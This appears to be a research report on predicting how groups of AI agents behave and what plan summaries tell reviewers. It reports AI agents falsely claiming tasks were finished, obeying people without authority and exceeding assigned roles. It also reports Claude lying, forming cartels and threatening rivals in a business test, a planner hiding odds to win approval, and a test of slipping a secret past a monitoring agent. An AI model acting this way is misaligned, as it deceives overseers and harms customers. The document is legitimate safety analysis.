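| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended when one agent shut the others out, or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, by various means |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before the agents reversed the outcome and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

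In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which version of the program ran best. In one, the agent working in the language Rust proposed the contest because it correctly expected that the others would accept and that Rust would win. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent predicting its peers and the outcome, but the contest also led the two losing agents to give up their assigned tasks.

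The researchers had reason to expect some conflict because they based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use. They do not say whether they predicted how often each model would reach a truce. They suspect that reaching a truce depends partly on whether a model considers how others will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

### Groups that follow the majority

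Agents can also converge when their choice has no consequences. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), agents chose between two meaningless options, with half the group starting on each. At each step, one agent saw every other agent's current choice and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nobody told them to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

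Let *m* be the share of agents supporting option A minus the share supporting option B. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support A, then *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 will choose A 60% of the time, and an agent with a β of 3 will choose it 77% of the time.

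Even when everyone else agrees, an agent chooses the other option with a probability of about *e*^(−2β). If β is 2, this probability is 1.8%, so a group of 50 has about one dissenter at any moment and a group of 1,000 has about 18. A group of *N* agents can therefore reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly ½ ln *N*, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows.

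De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tested. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

Someone who has measured β can thus forecast whether a group will agree and roughly how long it will take, but not which option it will choose, because the group starts evenly split and a small random lead determines the choice. The researchers had expected agents to follow the majority. They were surprised by how precisely the agents' behavior fitted a formula that physicists use for magnets, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

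Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment left out rewards, unequal information and right answers. De Marzo told Öz that the experiment did not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Whether a group is as safe as its members

Following the majority can lead agents to a position they would not otherwise choose. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, including many pairs in which the models did not regard the two opinions as equal. In one case, 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved towards the same opinion. When 90% of them started with the other opinion, nearly every run ended with all of them holding it. For this model, the same could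 happen with more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

Anderson argues more generally that many safety properties do not carry over from single agents to groups. A group may be hard to monitor even if each of its members is easy to monitor, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. In several recent incidents, groups of AI agents took part in real or attempted cyberattacks. Anderson notes that researchers, including Hammond and colleagues, had already warned of these kinds of failure, although no one can predict from a general warning when or where a failure will happen.

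Huang and colleagues describe a safeguard that disappeared in a group. When GPT-4o worked alone on ambiguous requests, it asked the user what they meant. When several copies divided up similar work, with one interpreting the request and the others carrying it out, they never asked. Given a request that named only "Springfield", the interpreting agent picked one of the many towns with that name. Each condition had only three trials.

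In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tried to make the agents fail and described eleven cases. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

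The researchers looked for failures without predicting which ones they would find. They wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do or to compare the two models. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study shows more about how agents respond to people than to one another.

### Whether stronger models coordinate better

Newer Claude models often coordinated better, as they did in the conflict over the program. In the game-building experiment, 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these changes made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in this experiment, got most of their changes in while working on the same files, though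 the games were bad in every case.

Another experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and the agents' separate facts combined pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These groups could have avoided the error if their members had recognised that the others lacked their information.

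However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. A stronger model may also be less predictable. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse where one agent fetched goods and another packed them, with a penalty for standing idle. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the packer, it started fetching goods itself in nine of ten runs. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, kept to its assigned job in all ten, although it lost points while waiting.

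Weak models can also make a group look safer than it would be with better ones. GPT-4o-mini agents failed in all ten attempts to get a secret number past another agent that was checking their messages. This is little evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise automatically from greater intelligence. In its experiments, stronger models seemed to do better when agents had a common goal or could negotiate, but Anthropic does not report the job-queue or pricing results separately for each model. All the agents were Claude models, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold in groups that mix models from several developers.

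### Forecasts made before the experiment

Most of these studies describe their results as emergent or unexpected without recording what anyone had expected. This makes it hard to tell whether an outcome was unpredictable or nobody had tried to predict it. The overloaded server is an example of the latter, since a short calculation would have been enough to predict it.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, recorded their forecasts in advance. In their experiment, 12 agents repeatedly met in pairs and chose between two answers, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers first measured how an agent's choice depended on how many of its last five partners had given a particular answer. They then forecast how often the remaining agents would give that answer after some agents were replaced with ones that always gave it. The forecast was a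 fixed point, meaning a rate that would stay the same as the remaining agents responded to how often everyone else gave the answer.

| Agents replaced | Forecast rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The average error was 0.6 percentage points. Forecasting 65% every time would have given an average error of 2.9 points, so the method did better than a constant forecast, though the range of outcomes was narrow. Testing an agent alone worked much less well. A forecast based on single-agent tests was 18 points too high even before any agents were replaced.

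The group's behaviour was therefore predictable, but only from observations of agents interacting. Forecasts for groups of 24 and 48 agents were also close but tended to be slightly too high. All the groups ran on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did one kind of task.

A forecast of this kind may not hold for another model, or even for another way of presenting the same information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed agents on a circle and let them move after reading a description of where the others were. When the agents strongly influenced one another, GPT agents synchronized if the description was a numerical summary but not if it was a histogram, and Claude agents did the reverse.

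Magistrali and Shani's agents also never saw the forecast and had no reason to defeat it, as capable planners might.

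## What a plan summary can tell reviewers when other AI systems are acting

Magistrali and Shani made accurate forecasts because they had first watched the agents interact. But a reviewer deciding whether to approve a plan may have only a summary written by one of the planners involved, and the summary's usefulness depends on what the other planners do.

### Three fleets and two roads

In an invented example, three delivery companies each run 100 trucks, and all 300 trucks use road A. A trip on road A takes 20 + *n*/10 minutes when *n* trucks use it, so it currently takes 50 minutes. Road B is longer but empty, and a trip there takes 30 + *n*/10 minutes when *n* trucks use it. Each company has its own planner, which sends the whole fleet down one road. The planners are equally capable, have the same data and choose at the same time without communicating.

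In its summary, each planner recommends switching to road B because this will cut the trip from 50 to 40 minutes. This prediction is correct if only one fleet switches.

| Fleets that switch to B | Trip on A | Trip on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes | – |
| One | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Two | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Three | – | 60 minutes |

If all three reviewers approve the switch, every trip will take 60 minutes, which is worse than before.

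A planner that foresees this has to consider how likely the other two fleets are to switch. Suppose each switches with probability *q*, so that 2*q* of them switch on average. Each fleet that switches adds 10 minutes to the trip on B and takes 10 minutes off the trip on A. The planner's own trip therefore averages 40 + 20*q* minutes if it switches and 50 − 20*q* if it stays. Both averages are 45 minutes when *q* is 1/4. If all three planners switch with that probability, none can shorten its average trip by choosing differently, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

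The chance that no fleet switches is then (3/4)³, or 27 in 64. The chance that exactly one switches is also 27 in 64, the chance that exactly two switch is 9 in 64, and the chance that all three switch is 1 in 64.

The game also has equilibria with definite choices, where one fleet switches, the other two stay, and every trip takes 40 minutes. All three companies would prefer this, but the planners cannot settle which fleet should move. If the same fleets met every morning, they might soon solve the problem, because once exactly one fleet had switched, nobody would gain by changing roads again. We therefore assume that a planner faces this choice with two unfamiliar fleets each day.

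### Three reasons for the same gap

If a summary doesn't forecast how many fleets will end up on road B, there are three possible reasons.

The planner may be hiding what it believes. In that case, it has calculated that if it switches, its trip has a 56% chance of taking 40 minutes, a 38% chance of taking 50 and a 6% chance of taking 60. It reports only the 40 minutes, perhaps to keep the summary short or because good news is more likely to win approval.

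The planner may instead have made an honest mistake, forecasting 40 minutes because it assumed that the other fleets would stay on road A.

Or the planner may know the odds but be unable to say how many fleets will switch tomorrow, because the other planners are choosing at random. Its summary should still give the odds, since leaving them out would hide information the planner has.

Asking how likely the other fleets are to switch helps separate these cases. The mistaken planner will say that they almost certainly won't, and its record will soon show that it is wrong, because at equilibrium there is only a 6% chance of five days in a row without a switch by any fleet it meets. Asking how long the trip would take if another fleet switched won't separate the cases, since any of the planners could work out that the answer is 50 minutes.

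A planner hiding the odds might give the same answer, but its other decisions could reveal this. If it tells customers to allow an hour for a trip that its summary puts at 40 minutes, it is probably planning for delays it has not reported. Reviewers might also look inside the planner, since Sobotka and colleagues' probe estimated an opponent's behaviour better than the models' own answers did.

The claim that no definite forecast exists is the hardest to confirm, because a planner may fail to find a pattern that is there. A reviewer could give the same data to a second forecaster. If that forecaster can predict which mornings the other fleets will switch, the first planner missed a pattern.

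A reviewer could spot the problem without any of these tests by reading all three fleets' summaries together. Each summary lists road B as the recommended route and gives a trip time that is possible only if the other two fleets avoid that road. But the companies are separate, so each reviewer normally sees only one summary.

### What a better summary contains

A more useful summary for one of the fleets could still be short:

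| Part of the summary | What the planner reports |
|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | If we switch, the trip takes 40 minutes if neither other fleet switches, 50 if one does and 60 if both do. If we stay, it takes 50, 40 or 30. |
| Assumptions about peers | The two other fleets have the same data, choose independently and each switch 25% of the time. |
| Range of outcomes | If we switch, there is a 56% chance of 40 minutes, 38% of 50 and 6% of 60. The average is 45, the same as if we stay. |
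| Horizon | The trip times are for tomorrow. The odds hold until the roads or the other fleets' planners change. |
| Signs that call for a new review | Other fleets have switched in 17 or more of the last 40 cases, or a company in the area has replaced its planner. |

The conditional forecasts are the most reliable part of the summary because they depend only on the roads. A reviewer can check them against traffic data without knowing how the other planners work.

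Stating the assumptions lets the reviewer see what would change the advice. Switching is better only if the other fleets each switch less than 25% of the time. If they switch half the time, the trip takes 50 minutes on average for a fleet that switches and 40 for one that stays. The reviewer therefore needs to know only whether the actual rate is above or below 25%. At equilibrium it is exactly 25%, so switching saves no time on average, and a summary that promised to save ten minutes would be wrong.

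The assumption that the planners choose independently matters just as much. If the three planners were copies that always made the same choice, each could still switch 25% of the time, but its trip would take 60 minutes whenever it switched and 50 whenever it stayed. The average would be 52.5 minutes, so the fleets would do better if they never switched.

The range of possible outcomes matters when the harm from a bad outcome is greater than the benefit from a good one. A company carrying fresh fish might accept an average trip of 45 minutes but not a 6% chance that the trip takes an hour.

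The horizon has to allow for changes in the other planners as well as in the traffic. If the planners' learning is chaotic, even their probabilities can be forecast only up to the prediction horizon described earlier.

The signs that trigger a new review should be rare when the assumptions are right and common when they are wrong. If other fleets really switch 25% of the time, there is only about a 1% chance that they will switch in 17 or more of 40 cases. If they switch 17 times in 40, staying on road A saves seven minutes on average.

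A new review may come too late if the planners act quickly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that failures among AI agents can spread faster than a person can step in. They suggest automatic limits and pauses as a backstop. When such limits protect a shared resource, they advise keeping the exact thresholds secret so that agents cannot game them. The signs in a plan summary could also need to be kept secret if other planners can read it.

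### When other planners can read the summary

If other planners see a summary, they will react to it, and the effect depends on how much their interests conflict with those of the planner that wrote it.

In matching pennies, each player wins what the other loses. If A reveals that it will toss a fair coin, B cannot use the information, because Heads and Tails are still equally good for B. But if A reveals that it will show Heads, B will show Tails and A will certainly lose its dollar. Lying would not help A for long, since B would learn to ignore A's announcements.

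The fleets can gain from disclosure. If one planner announces before the others choose that it will take road B, and they believe it, each of them does best to stay on road A, whatever the third fleet does. Every trip then takes 40 minutes, so the planner saves five minutes on average by revealing its choice. Its published forecast of 40 minutes is a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after the others react. The planner also has no reason to bluff, since its own trip would take 50 minutes if it went back to road A.

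But if all three planners announce at the same moment that they will take road B, and believe one another, all three will go back to road A and the trip will take 50 minutes again.

A reviewer can limit the harm from disclosure by asking for the odds and conditional forecasts before the system acts, and for the actual choice only afterwards. If the reviewer must know the choice beforehand, it is worth paying to keep it secret. In matching pennies, a 5% risk of a leak costs A five cents a round on average.

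Openness between planners can also harm other people. Sellers that can match prices through a public listings board, as in Anthropic's experiment, might willingly publish their plan summaries too, at their customers' expense.

### Whether to trust the forecast or replace it

One view is that reviewers should give little weight to a plan summary's forecast of any systemic outcome. Even if the other fleets play the equilibrium, a fleet that switches has only a 56% chance of the predicted 40-minute trip. If the other planners follow the same naive reasoning, it has no chance.

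Existing safety tests give reviewers little reason to be more trusting. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and argue that evaluations of single agents cannot predict effects such as collusion or cascading failures. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). None of the four benchmarks was chosen to cover multi-agent risks, so this result bears on groups only indirectly. But if a good score on one single-agent test is a poor guide to an agent's score on another, it is probably an even poorer guide to how the agent will behave in a group.

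The opposing view is that reviewers need some forecast, and that a capable planner's will usually be better than a human analyst's. The other fleets' random choices make the analyst's forecast less accurate too. Suppose an analyst ignores the other fleets and forecasts a 40-minute trip on road B, while a planner that uses the probabilities of their choices forecasts 45 minutes. At equilibrium, the analyst's average squared error is 62.5 and the planner's is 37.5. AI systems also now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. And the average behaviour of a large group is sometimes regular even when its daily behaviour is not.

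This argument is stronger for probabilities and averages than for definite outcomes. It also has two weaknesses. First, AI systems' forecasting record comes from events they took no part in. Second, a planner seeking approval has an incentive to skew its forecast. Asking a separate AI system for the forecast would address the second weakness but not the first.

A third view is that people should rely less on prediction and more on agreements, shared protocols and joint tests. For example, the three companies could agree on a rota in which a different fleet takes road B each day. Every trip would take 40 minutes, and a company that broke the agreement would lengthen its own trip to 50. A reviewer would then only have to predict whether the other planners will keep to the rota, which is much easier than predicting what they would choose without one.

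Agreements work less well when a party can gain by breaking them. Reid and colleagues note that if agents draw on a limited shared resource, a company that restrains its own agents will lose out to companies that do not. They conclude that the limits must come from rules that bind everyone. Some agreements are also undesirable. In the example, a rota for trucks helps all three companies and harms nobody, but an agreement between sellers to take turns offering the lowest price would harm their customers.

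In the fleet example, a rota is the best option if the companies can arrange one. If they can't, the planner's odds are still useful, but a promise of 40 minutes isn't. In a game like matching pennies, no agreement on what each side will play can help both players, so the odds are the most a reviewer can expect.

### Testing planners together

Joint tests are useful because reviewers who read each agent's plan separately can miss what the group is doing. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude in a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave these to separate Claude agents. An accurate summary of each task would have looked harmless too.

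Reid and colleagues' framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, explains who is in a position to test a group of agents. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the rules that all the agents share. Applied to the fleets, the tiers look like this:

| Tier | Example with the fleets | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | One company owns all three fleets | Compare the three plans and let only one fleet switch |
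| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | The companies use the same freight platform | Ask the platform for joint tests or a limit on trucks using road B |
| Open environment: no common authority | The other fleets are strangers | Limit the harm to the company's own fleet if the others behave badly |

Reid and colleagues give their own example, which resembles the fleets. Many households use AI agents to find the cheapest energy or insurance. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then also raises its price. Although each agent is doing its job, their combined switching keeps the market unstable. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, along with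 market-wide monitoring that can trigger automatic pauses.

Under federated governance, a company cannot test the whole system alone because it cannot inspect the other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They recommend that the shared rules require joint tests in a common environment. Without joint tests, a company can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps using copies of its own, but the results will depend heavily on how it builds them.

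In the fleet example, a trip on road B will take 40 minutes in testing if the stand-ins always stay on road A, but 60 minutes if they are copies that always choose the same road as the planner. The true average against independent planners at equilibrium is 45 minutes.

Even a joint test with the real planners can miss rare outcomes. All three fleets switch on the same morning only once in 64 mornings on average, so a test of 20 simulated mornings has a 73% chance of missing the worst traffic jam. The companies would need to simulate about 190 mornings to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

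Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents that have adapted their strategies. They recommend updating the tests regularly and checking whether the agent's own behaviour has drifted. They add that in open environments, a test can show that another agent has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because the agent may have a reason to hide what it can do.

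Few organisations face these problems on a large scale yet. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most used agents for internal work or narrow customer-service tasks. Businesses rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another. The framework lists possible controls without prescribing any, and it notes that open environments lack much of the necessary infrastructure, such as a trusted way to verify an agent's identity.

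### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, including interactions between agents. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272, 109 said they had expertise in multi-agent risks.

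The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that stayed above 10% with those precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

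The experts' comments differ in much the same way as the views on plan summaries. One expected that people would lose track of millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen, and that society would by then depend on them too much to switch them off. Another thought that interactions between agents mostly make other risks worse, and that transparency and controls on deployed systems could manage them.

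The experts also disagreed about whether companies that provide computing and network services should be responsible for multi-agent risks. One argued that they should, because much of the traffic between agents and their tools passes through these companies' services. Saeri and colleagues regard this as a dispute about values that more data would not settle. The experts were not asked which precautions would work, so the survey cannot show whether agreements, joint tests or better forecasts would help most.

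### What developers report and what the rules require

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In late August 2026, Anderson found very little in these cards about groups of agents. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what agents could do together. The only other multi-agent test in any system card was Vending Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing businesses.

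In the Arena test, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training to make it resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to some business-specific training. It left both out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. A reviewer reading Claude's business plans one at a time might not have noticed the cartels.

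CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises four main duties that the European Union's AI Act gives providers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. "Systemic risk" here means large-scale harm from very capable models, which differs from a systemic outcome produced by several agents. None of the duties in the summary mentions interaction with other AI systems, but a provider could test for it under either of the first two.

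Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and its safety chapter as relevant to only a few providers. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers these providers' models, not the AI systems that companies build with them. A delivery company that built a fleet planner on another firm's model would therefore not normally fall under it.

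The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators to work on digital matters. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) describes agents as able to interact with other agents, but it is meant to inform debate and sets no rules. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights the DRCF paper's findings that agents fixed prices and colluded in simulations.

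The regulators have since become more direct. According to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), they pointed out in October that existing law still applies to AI agents. In November they told companies launching personal agents to talk to them "early and openly", because some had not.

It is often unclear how existing law applies when several agents cause harm together. Reid and colleagues note that some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive enough to hold one contributor responsible. If all three fleets switch and every trip takes an hour, each company can show that its plan would have worked if the others had stayed on road A. Any one company could also have prevented the worst of the delay by staying there.
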